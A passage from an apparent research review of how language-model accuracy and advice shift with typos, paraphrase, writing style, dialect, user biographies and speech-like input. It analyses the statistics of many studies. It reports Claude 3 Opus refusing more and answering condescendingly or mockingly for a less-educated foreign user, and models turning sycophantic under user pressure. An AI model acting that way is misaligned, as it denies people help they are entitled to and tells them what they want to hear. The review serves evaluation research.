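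Losses also varied by language. At the same error rate, the Gemma models lost nothing in English or Greek, under 3% in German and French, and 9% to 12% in Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Russian. Zhao and colleagues attribute this pattern to the amount of training data and familiarity with the Latin alphabet. That can't be the whole explanation, because Greek has its own alphabet and the Qwen models lost slightly less in Russian (4.7%) than in English (5.6%). The Qwen models' largest loss was 17.5%, in Bengali.

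### Does rewording do any harm?

In Brittlebench, seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points when questions were reworded, and two of the Llama models scored higher. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) got quite different results in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, where they had a language model replace words with synonyms and, separately, change the syntax, for example from active to passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, and syntax changes by 1.6.

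One likely reason for the disagreement is that Kostić and colleagues also rewrote the answer options. In a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are established psychology terms, so a student who knew the subject might also struggle with the new version.

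The results on SQuAD, a reading test where models copy the answer from a passage, fit this explanation. The instructions for its synonym edits required the answer to stay unchanged. Synonym edits lowered scores by 3.4 points and syntax edits by 2.7, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, so most of the gap seen on MMLU disappeared. Much of the MMLU loss may therefore come from removing technical terms, which is a different problem from everyday variation in wording.

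*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. Most models did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, 28 of them scored higher on the original wording than on a typical random mix of wordings. However, MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so scores on different random mixes probably vary by only a fraction of a point, and even a tiny loss would be noticeable. The result is therefore compatible with the small losses in Brittlebench.

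Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models have memorised some of the original questions. More models did worse on reworded questions from the older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that changes that keep the text fluent do more harm than misspellings. Averaged over five large models, rewriting GSM8K questions in a casual style changed whether the answer was right on 4.0% of them, compared with 0.8% for a spelling error. Brittlebench found the reverse, but it puts typos in about half of the words, whereas a spelling edit in FLUKE is meant to be minimal, such as one missing letter.

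The FLUKE percentages are based on about 100 questions per edit, and they count any changed result, whether better or worse. For GPT-5, style edits changed four results and spelling edits changed one. The largest effect on GSM8K, 12.8%, came from adding a negation, which can change the correct answer and so tests something other than tolerance of phrasing.

Different edits matter for different tasks. When models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, switching to the passive voice changed 26% of results and spelling errors changed 5.5%. When they had to find names in a text, changing the capitalization had more effect (11.5%) than making the style casual (8.8%), probably because capital letters help identify names.

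Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewordings might be easy to handle because models do better on text that a model wrote, or because GPT-4o made the language more standard. There is some evidence against the simplest form of the first idea. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, yet its own GSM8K score fell by 5.3 points, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4.1 and 4.9 for GPT-4o. Similarly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 9.3 points lower on MMLU with synonyms produced by a compressed version of the same model.

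The second idea, that GPT-4.1 mini standardised the wording, could explain why some Llama models improved. But all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested still lost 3 to 6 points on GSM8K. Some of those losses may come from faulty paraphrases, since human annotators confirmed that the paraphrase matched the original question in only 92% to 98% of pairs, although stricter checks left the paper's conclusions unchanged. A direct test would compare model-written and human-written paraphrases of the same questions.

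### Why some rankings look stable

Romanou and colleagues report that a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. But Lunardi and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.9 on every benchmark.

These results differ less than they appear to. Without ties, τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs swapped. The 63% measure counts a ranking as changed if any pair swaps, so it would count this one as changed too.

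Whether an edit changes the ranking also depends on which models are compared. Average accuracy in the study by Lunardi and colleagues ranged from 24% to 87%, and an edit that lowers scores by a few points can't reorder models that far apart. In Brittlebench, only 1.7 points separated the two 70B Llama models. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points but barely changed the ranking (τ = 0.98), because most models lost a similar amount. A benchmark with one phrasing can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two with similar scores.

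### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from their phrasing. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model gets right, and p̄ the share of all its answers that are right. Then

Y − p̄ = (Y − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p̄)

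Now square both sides and average over all questions and versions. The cross term vanishes because Y − pᵢ averages to zero within each question. For a single question, the average of (Y − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so

total variance = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term measures item difficulty and is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second term measures prompt sensitivity and is zero if no edit changes a result. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total. The table shows this calculation for four invented questions, where p̄ is 0.5.

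| Question | Clean | Typos | Padded | Reworded | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p̄)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.094 |

The total variance is 0.25, and the brittleness score is 0.094/0.25, or 37.5%. Yet the model scores 50% on every version, so comparing averages would show no effect. If the model had answered C correctly in the clean version instead of the one with typos, the four scores would be 75%, 25%, 50% and 50%, and the brittleness score would still be 37.5%.

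Prompt sensitivity made up about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Because the brittleness score is a share of the variance, a very accurate model can still have a high score. A model that fails exactly one version in ten of every question is right 90% of the time but has a brittleness score of 100%.

The full derivation has a third term, for variation between repeated runs of an identical prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so this variation is counted in the second term, and they therefore treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit. In the example, the model might have missed B by chance rather than because of the typos. The sensitivity score also depends on the choice of edits, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

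### Scoring rules and chance

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from crude scoring. They tested seven models with 12 differently worded templates for the instructions and answer format. Common scoring rules look for an answer in an exact form or compare the probabilities that a model gives to each option. Under such a rule, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the meaning of the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, but 12 scores that far apart can't have so small a standard deviation, so 1.7 is more likely.)

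A better scoring program can work as well as a model judge. On MATH, where the program recognised equivalent expressions, Hua and colleagues found that rankings were just as stable with the program as with Gemini as the judge.

This objection applies to parts of Brittlebench, which accepts a multiple-choice answer only inside a required tag, and it may also apply to its GSM8K results. Qwen3 32B scored 65% there on clean questions, compared with 94% in tests by Faghih and colleagues, who treated different forms of the same number as equal. The settings differed in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that Brittlebench marked many correct answers wrong. Padding then reduced the score to 20%, and answer format may also explain some of that drop.

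But better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The result was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA. They present this as evidence of stability, but the result still depended on the template for more than a quarter of the questions. Their templates changed only the instructions and format, whereas users also vary the question itself.

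Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the questions and accepted free-form answers. They set the models to choose the most probable next token every time, which removes most of the randomness. Taking the most common result across the paraphrases raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K by 1.5 points, but that result differed from the result for the original wording on 12.7% of questions.

They report mismatches for up to 23% of questions and describe these as switches between correct and incorrect, but some must be between a wrong answer and no attempt at an answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's mismatch rate was 21.8%. But it answered only 9.1% of the original questions correctly, and the most common result was correct for only 6.8%, so at most 15.9% of questions can have switched between right and wrong.

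Chance is a bigger problem for studies that run each prompt once and don't measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Most of the changes that FLUKE reports on GSM8K are smaller than the 7.5% of answers that switched when Hu, Segura and colleagues ran identical questions twice. The two studies used different models and settings, but effects this small need repeated runs before anyone can attribute them to the wording.

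### Changed answers behind a steady average

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, made those repeated runs and subtracted the noise. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of each question and left the question itself unchanged, so their test resembles a cluttered conversation more than a typo. Each model answered every question 20 times with the added words and 20 times without them.

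For each question, Δᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers. Instability is the average absolute value of Δᵢ. If one question goes from 90% correct to 50% and another from 30% to 70%, average accuracy stays at 60% but instability is 40 points. A second measure is the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

Both measures would be above zero even if the clutter had no effect. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, its accuracy on two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 12 percentage points on average through chance alone. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers given without clutter, then subtracted it. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

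| Model | Accuracy without clutter | Change in average | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's average score barely changed, but its accuracy fell by 15.9 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-4o-audio could also have done much worse on some questions in VocalBench-DF's speech tests, even though irrelevant talk before a question hardly changed its average score.

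It is difficult to predict which questions will be affected. On average, the changes were uncorrelated between models, so testing one model is almost no help in predicting where another will fail. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. A model's uncertainty about a question was modestly correlated with the size of the change (rank correlation 0.21), but not with whether the clutter helped or hurt.

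These models ran with no reasoning or the minimum their settings allowed, and more reasoning partly reduced the instability. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that ran without reasoning. It and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the newest models in any of these experiments. No experiment tested a model released in the second half of 2026.

Rewording a prompt can also change a model's individual answers while its average accuracy stays about the same. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested many prompts that asked Llama 3 70B to extract information from medical records. Prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often the model's answers changed across three paraphrases. Some of the most accurate prompts were among the least stable, so a hospital that chose its prompt by accuracy alone could easily pick an unstable one.

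## Experiments that change the writer's style: accuracy, advice, refusals and honesty

People's writing differs in sentence length, use of technical terms and how often they add "I think", as well as in spelling and choice of synonyms. Researchers imitate these differences by having a language model rewrite a whole message. This comes closer to ordinary variation than editing single words does, but the model can also change the content and may misrepresent how a group of people writes.

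### Twelve hundred imagined writers

Truong and colleagues began with 100 short character descriptions, mostly about people's jobs and interests. They made 12 versions of each by adding a detail about the person's native language, gender or sexual identity, education, or age. Two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B, rewrote benchmark questions as each of the 1,200 characters might phrase them. The questions came from CoQA (short answers about a passage), CosmosQA (common-sense multiple choice) and DS-1000 (data-science programming).

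Any rewriting by a model might lower scores, so the researchers also had the same models rewrite every question in Standard American English and used those versions as a baseline. They removed rewrites that no longer implied the correct answer. A rewrite could be vaguer than the original and still be kept if a careful reader could work out the answer.

Ten open models then answered the questions. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy on CosmosQA was 78% with the best-scoring quarter of characters and 73% with the worst-scoring quarter. On DS-1000, the figures were 18% and 12%. The paper gives average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points for the three benchmarks, but these are probably relative changes, since Qwen's 6-point drop on DS-1000 is a third of its higher score.

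On CoQA, the characters that lowered one model's score usually lowered the others' too (correlation 0.84), so a user with a style that lowers one model's score would gain little by switching models. The correlation was weaker on DS-1000 (0.44). On CosmosQA, which tests common sense, it was almost zero (0.07), so one model's score with a character generally didn't help predict another's.

Even so, 14 characters were in the bottom quarter on all three benchmarks, including CosmosQA, for at least six of the ten models. Nine of their descriptions included "less than high school-educated" and four included "elderly". The worst-scoring characters' rewrites generally had simpler sentences and more hedges, while the best-scoring ones had more nouns and more academic vocabulary. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the test, did badly with nearly all 14.

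Nobody checked whether older people or people who left school early write like this, and Truong and colleagues say that their characters do not represent how any group writes. The experiment is good evidence that plain, hesitant prose can lower scores even when the grammar is correct, but much weaker evidence about which people receive worse answers.

### When a search comes before the answer

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever converts the question into an embedding and looks for passages with similar embeddings. A language model then answers using the highest-ranked passages. Unusual phrasing can therefore cause problems both when the retriever searches and when the model reads.

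Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Out of Style*, using two retrievers, nine open language models and four sets of factual questions. GPT-4o mini rewrote the questions to be less formal, harder to read or more polite. Programs also added typos or translated the questions into Afrikaans and back. One informal rewrite changed "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" to "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!"

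The additional words can move the embedding away from the passage that names the author. On MS MARCO, a set of questions from Bing searches, the older retriever found the answer in its top five passages for 25% of questions, but informal wording cut that rate by 40%, to about 15%. The newer retriever's rate fell by 16%. The right passage often just moved down the list. Typos, for example, cut the older retriever's success rate by 22% when it returned five passages but by 12% when it returned 100.

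Suppose a language model answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the right passage and 30% when it doesn't. If the retriever finds the passage for 60% of formal questions, the system answers 66% of them correctly. If it finds the passage for only 50% of informal questions, the system answers 60% of those correctly, even though the language model handles both styles equally well. If the model also had trouble with informal wording, accuracy on those questions would fall further.

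The measurements fit this explanation. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the rewrites lowered scores by an average of 22.5% with search and 10.8% without it. Informal wording had almost no effect when the models answered without search, so nearly all of the harm it caused with search came from the retriever.

The size of the loss also depends on the scoring method. In the main results, an answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words. Cao and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini judge the answers from one system, which used the newer retriever and Qwen2.5 72B. The table shows that system's relative losses, in per cent.

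| Change to the question | PopQA, matching words | PopQA, model judge | MS MARCO, matching words | MS MARCO, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less formal | 10.7 | 11.8 | 20.7 | 4.1 |
| More polite | 7.4 | 6.8 | 16.6 | 1.8 |
| Harder to read | 16.3 | 19.4 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| Typos | 19.3 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Translated and back | 33.7 | 35.6 | 27.5 | 15.2 |

The two methods agree closely on PopQA, where the answer is usually a name. On MS MARCO, most of the apparent harm from informal and polite wording disappears when the judge scores the answers, probably because the models had given correct answers in different words.

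Translation did the most damage, but it is a poor imitation of a person's style because it can corrupt names. In one question, it changed "HMS Blankney" to "HMS Blankey". The annotators who checked the rewrites allowed up to two changed characters in a name, so they would have accepted this one. If a retriever fails because it searches for the wrong ship, that doesn't show that it can't handle casual English.

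### Dialect in typed text

The interviews with Black and white Americans left open whether dialect grammar makes a text model's answers worse or only makes the text harder to predict. In *PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Lacalamita (2026) tested whether such grammar changes the answers at all. Three fairly small models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B, recommended films and rated how appropriate it would be to share information about people in an educational setting. Lacalamita changed the prompts' grammar using rules based on a database of English varieties, and also added typos and had a language model translate prompts into dialects.

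The grammatical rules had very little effect. In all three models, typos and dialect translations moved the film recommendations towards generic titles with higher ratings and made the privacy ratings more restrictive.

The translations may have mattered more than the rules because several features of a dialect have an effect together that none has alone, or because the translator changed something besides the dialect. Since a highly rated film is not a wrong answer, the thesis provides evidence that users who write differently get different suggestions, but not that they get worse ones.

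Training may cause some of the differences in how models handle dialects. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, which can reward standard English. Lacalamita cites work by Ryan and colleagues in which this training improved overall performance at predicting the purpose of a dialogue, but widened the gap between American, Nigerian and Indian English from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

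### Nine edits to patients' messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studied the medical advice that models give. It used 61 questions from cancer patients, with medical summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. It excluded conditions for which gender matters.

The nine edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain language ("maybe") or colourful language ("Oh god"), replaced full stops with exclamation marks, inserted typos or extra spaces, and put all the text in lower or upper case. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med replied to the messages. Llama 3 8B then identified whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or another medical resource.

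The researchers also ran the unedited messages repeatedly to measure how often the advice changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from their results. The table shows the results after this subtraction for advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to "manage at home" wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
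| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the paper, however, 7–9% is the additional share of recommendations that changed in either direction. The paper reports about 5% for changes towards managing at home, although the nine figures in its table average 3.8%. For typos, the increase in changes towards managing at home was not statistically significant.

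Even the smaller figure counts only patients whom a model first advised to seek care and then told to stay at home. It doesn't subtract those whose advice changed the other way, so it isn't a net rise. Overall accuracy on these messages did not fall, so some of the other changes must have corrected mistakes. Gourabathina and colleagues report the dangerous errors separately because those corrections don't help a patient who should see a doctor and doesn't.

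Swapping the patient's gender changed about as much advice as typos did, which makes much of the effect look like general instability. Uncertain language is a less clear case. "I think I've developed a rash" is slightly weaker evidence of a rash than "I've developed a rash", so a doctor might reasonably respond to the two messages differently.

The dangerous errors affected women more than men. Under most edits, models were more likely to stop recommending a visit to a clinician when the patient was female, including when she needed one. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men overall, but women were more often wrongly told to manage at home. The gap persisted when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

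The largest headline gap, about 7% more errors for women than for men, comes from the edit that added spaces. Only about 137 of the messages had a clinician's verdict to compare with. If half of those came from women, 7% corresponds to about five patients. Running four models several times on the same messages makes the results for those patients more precise but doesn't increase the number of patients.

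A second experiment scored the models' diagnoses on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Seven of the edits lowered accuracy by 5% to 9%. The average fall was 7.6% when models had to question a simulated patient and 7.5% when they received the original written case. Conversation therefore seems to have made no difference, even though the paper describes the problem as worse there. Oddly, edits as different as capital letters and a change of gender lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

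### Would a clinician have changed the advice too?

Changes in a model's advice matter more if doctors would have given the same advice whatever the style. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Three students read each of 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The texts included cases with the gender swapped, messages in uncertain or colourful language, and cases that GPT-4 had turned into conversations or summaries.

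The paper concludes that gender and style affected the models more than they affected the students. It measures consistency by mutual information, which is how much the decision on the original text helps predict the decision on an edited one. This is a poor measure here because the models nearly always gave the same answer, almost never recommending managing at home.

Suppose a model recommends it to one patient in 100 and never changes a decision after the edit. The mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because there was little uncertainty to begin with. A student who recommends it to half of all patients, and changes one decision in five after the edit, scores 0.28 bits. The student therefore looks more than three times as consistent as the model, even though only the student changed any decisions.

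For conversations and summaries, the researchers counted the share of decisions that changed. On this measure, the students were about 20% less consistent than the models. The students recommended managing at home much more often after reading a summary, possibly because GPT-4 had left out or played down symptoms. The paper contrasts models that react to style with people who react to format, but the change of measure could have produced some or all of that contrast. Counting changed decisions for the style edits too would make the comparison fairer.

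MIT News also quoted the researchers' claim that follow-up work had found that changes in style didn't affect human clinicians' accuracy. That work appears to be MedPerturb, which didn't measure accuracy. Until a study measures the accuracy of experienced doctors, it remains uncertain how much better clinicians cope with style than models do.

### Style and stated identity

A message can reveal something about its writer through its style or through facts it states. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have stored a user's job or nationality, even when the current question is in standard English. A model might give that user worse answers because of who they are, and handling informal language better would not fix this.

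In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on school science and common misconceptions. The wording of the questions stayed the same. The study appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, but all three models were available by mid-2024, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

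Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The refusal rates of GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not rise. Among Claude's refusals to less educated users, the researchers judged 44% condescending or mocking. Some of their examples contain a correct answer written in imitation broken English. If the scoring counted these as refusals because Claude did not choose an option in the expected form, the true refusal rate was lower.

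These biographies mix identity with style. One of them begins, "I come from small village in Russia, not much school there", so Claude could have reacted to the user's English as well as their schooling. A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix separates the two better by using biographies with very similar wording and identical hobbies, and varying only the education and the country. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

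| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by only 4 for the less educated American and 1 for the highly educated Iranian. Style can't explain this, so Claude must have responded to the combination of country and education. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama lost accuracy with every biography and did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text alone may have lowered its accuracy.

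The appendix used only one biography of each kind, so a detail such as a hobby could have influenced the results. Its design is still right for the research question, and repeating it with many biographies and current models would cost little. A fuller version would also put the test questions to the model in each style, with and without the biography, to measure the effects of style and identity in the same experiment.

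### Rewording tests of honesty and sycophancy

Developers also test models for honesty and for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If rewording a question can change a medical recommendation, it might also change the results of these tests. A model could then look honest because of how the tester phrased the prompt.

In 2026, participants in a training course on AI safety spent five days looking for such effects. They used GPT-4o mini to produce 26 variations of each prompt, including typos and changes in formatting or tone. Fourteen models responded, and other models judged whether the replies were honest, sycophantic or attempts to persuade. Most variations had inconsistent effects. A change that raised one model's score on a test often lowered another model's score or had no effect on it. More capable models were not generally less affected, and changes of tone did not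 have larger effects than changes of formatting.

The clearest exception was presenting a situation as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in weaker models, though this pattern depended heavily on a few Llama models. On the sycophancy test, almost all models changed more after rewording than between repeated runs of the same prompt, but the difference was less clear on the other two tests.

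Samples this small would be expected to give inconsistent results whether or not wording matters. The honesty and persuasion tests each had two original prompts. Each model answered each original 20 times and each variation 4 times, so a comparison set 40 answers against 8. If a model is honest half the time, the standard error of the difference is about 19 percentage points, and only a change of nearly 40 points would be distinguishable from chance. Testing 26 variations on 14 models in three tests also gives 1,092 comparisons, of which about 55 would look significant at the 5% level even if wording never mattered.

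Averaging over the models reduces this noise, but it can't show whether a result extends beyond two prompts. Adding prompts would test that better than adding runs. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, so their scores could move very little in one direction.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) used a larger set of prompts, a benchmark of 90 items. In each item, a user cites a philosophical argument against a reasonable position, for example that a model with no lasting self has no reason to keep its commitments. GPT-4o compared each reply with the model's answer to a neutral prompt and judged whether the model had given way. Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often (23%) and Ministral 8B most often (87%).

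For four of the models, Au and Noronha added 180 paraphrases and 90 prompts with counter-arguments. They call this a test of robustness to paraphrase, but their table shows how answers changed as the conversation continued and doesn't compare the paraphrases with the originals. The only available comparison is for Nemotron, which gave way on 23.3% of the original items and 23.6% of the expanded set. Individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

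In the table on longer conversations, Nemotron recovered its original position in only 11.8% of cases and got worse in 31.6%, while Mistral Small recovered in 50.9%. These rates are also hard to compare directly, because Nemotron had held its position in about three-quarters of the cases at the start, so it had few positions to recover and more chances to get worse.

The judge's accuracy limits what either project can establish. On 152 replies, GPT-4o's verdict on whether the model had given way matched a human annotator's 78% of the time. Two human annotators agreed on only 70% of a smaller set of 30, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as giving way. If the judge's mistakes are equally common in both directions, they shrink the measured differences, so a true gap of 10 points between two phrasings would appear as about 5.5. This accuracy is enough to distinguish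 Nemotron from Ministral, but detecting the effect of a paraphrase would require a very large sample.

Mistakes that depend on style are worse, because a larger sample does not remove them. Au and Noronha acknowledge that their scoring mixes changes of position with hedging. If a hesitant question draws a more hesitant reply, the judge may record that the model gave way when it only became more polite. People could check for this mistake by grading a sample of replies to each phrasing without seeing the prompts.

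## The same question typed and spoken: which speech failures reach language models

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* compares typed and spoken questions. For this study, Hu and colleagues built HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), a set of 17 edits to written questions. Eleven imitate speech or the way dictation software transcribes it, and six add typing errors. Two more edits serve as controls. One moves the question ahead of the facts, and the other shuffles the options in multiple-choice tests.

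Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) answered questions from six benchmarks. Three contain arithmetic word problems, one contains programming tasks, and two are multiple choice. The models gave about 550,000 answers, and each edited question can be compared with its clean original.

HIVE used no audio, so it estimates how much difficulty would remain if speech recognition were perfect. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, wrote the imitation transcripts. Its casual versions have about 8 filler tokens in 69 words, or nearly 12%, instead of the intended 5%.

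### Losses from speech-like text and from typing errors

Hu and colleagues divide each benchmark's score after an edit by its score before the edit, then average these ratios across benchmarks. A fall from 60% to 54% counts as a loss of 10%. The last column of the table includes only questions that a judge model classified as unchanged in meaning.

| Change to the question | Relative loss | Loss with meaning unchanged |
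|---|---|---|
| Casual speech | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Prepared speech | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Casual speech, fillers deleted | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Casual speech, tidied by Qwen | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Casual speech, tidied by Llama | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Casual speech, compressed | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Random wrong letter | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Neighbouring key | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Two letters swapped | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Extra neighbouring letter | 2.1% | 1.9% |
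| Letter repeated | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Space missed | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The six speech-like versions lost 9.7% on average, and the six versions with typing errors lost 3.0%. But only the first two rows imitate what a person said, while the next four show casual speech after software has edited it. Without the compressed version, the speech-like versions lost 6.8% on average.

The difference between speech and typing also depends on the task. On arithmetic and programming, where a model has to construct its answer, speech-like text lowered scores by 6 to 7 percentage points more than typing errors did, and it was more harmful for every model. Leaving out the compressed version narrows this gap to about 3 to 5 points. There was no gap on multiple-choice questions. The edits left the answer options unchanged, which may have helped models work out what a garbled question meant.

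How much typing lowers accuracy depends on how badly people type. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of words contained an error, but it fell by 30 to 40 points on GSM8K when every word did. Putting three errors in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as putting one error in each of 50%. A very careless typist's errors could therefore reduce accuracy more than dictation does. The averages of 9.7% and 3.0% apply only to the error rates that Hu and colleagues chose.

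Results from another language and larger models give some support to the ranking of typing errors by harm. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested errors in jamo, the letters that make up Korean syllables. These errors did more harm than deleted spaces, including in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

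### Why deleting the fillers did not help

Deleting "um" and "like" from casual speech did not restore accuracy, as the table shows, which suggests that these fillers did not cause the loss. Adding fillers to a clean written question lowered scores by 4.4%, but a program inserted them about every four tokens, often where no speaker would ("how many sheets does I mean, he use").

Hu and colleagues examined 20 arithmetic questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in writing but incorrectly in casual speech. The model had misunderstood how the facts were related in 11 cases and lost track of the final question in 5, but it made no arithmetic mistakes in any of the 20.

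In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the model has to work out how many plays remain on two DVDs that have been played 356 and 135 times. Given the written version, the model calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. The casual version stated the 1,000-play limit within a long chain of clauses, and the model applied the limit to both DVDs together and calculated 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

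Stripping capitals and punctuation from the written questions lowered performance by only 2.7%, so missing punctuation doesn't explain this well. A written problem usually gives each fact its own sentence, which shows what the fact applies to, while casual speech runs the facts together, with or without fillers. Twenty questions from one model can't show how common this is, but they suggest a reason prepared speech, which keeps complete sentences, did about half as much harm.

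Only a small part of the loss can be due to the models having memorised the original wording from their training data and failing to recognise it in spoken form. Speech-like text lowered scores by 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 on a version with new names and numbers, and 7.1 on a set of newly written problems.

### The cost of compressing a request

The most harmful edit imitates a dictation tool that turns rambling speech into a short textbook question. The rewriter often changes the problem itself, and excluding the questions the judge rejected cuts the loss from 24.1% to 14.9%.

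Even the lower figure probably includes some altered questions, because the judge was the same small model that rewrote them. Hu and colleagues examined 20 failures by hand from among the questions the judge had accepted, and in three the question's meaning had changed. It is also odd that moving the question ahead of the facts, which changes only the order, lowered scores by 3.0% on all questions but by 23.3% on those the judge accepted. Either the judge accepted a small and unusual set of questions, or one of the figures is wrong.

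Hu and colleagues advise developers of dictation tools not to restructure what users say. Their results support this advice for a 7-billion-parameter rewriter told to make the text as short as possible. A commercial tool with a stronger model and gentler instructions might do much less damage. But the two versions that kept the original order and only tidied the wording were little or no better than the raw transcript.

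### Does the number of surviving tokens explain the losses?

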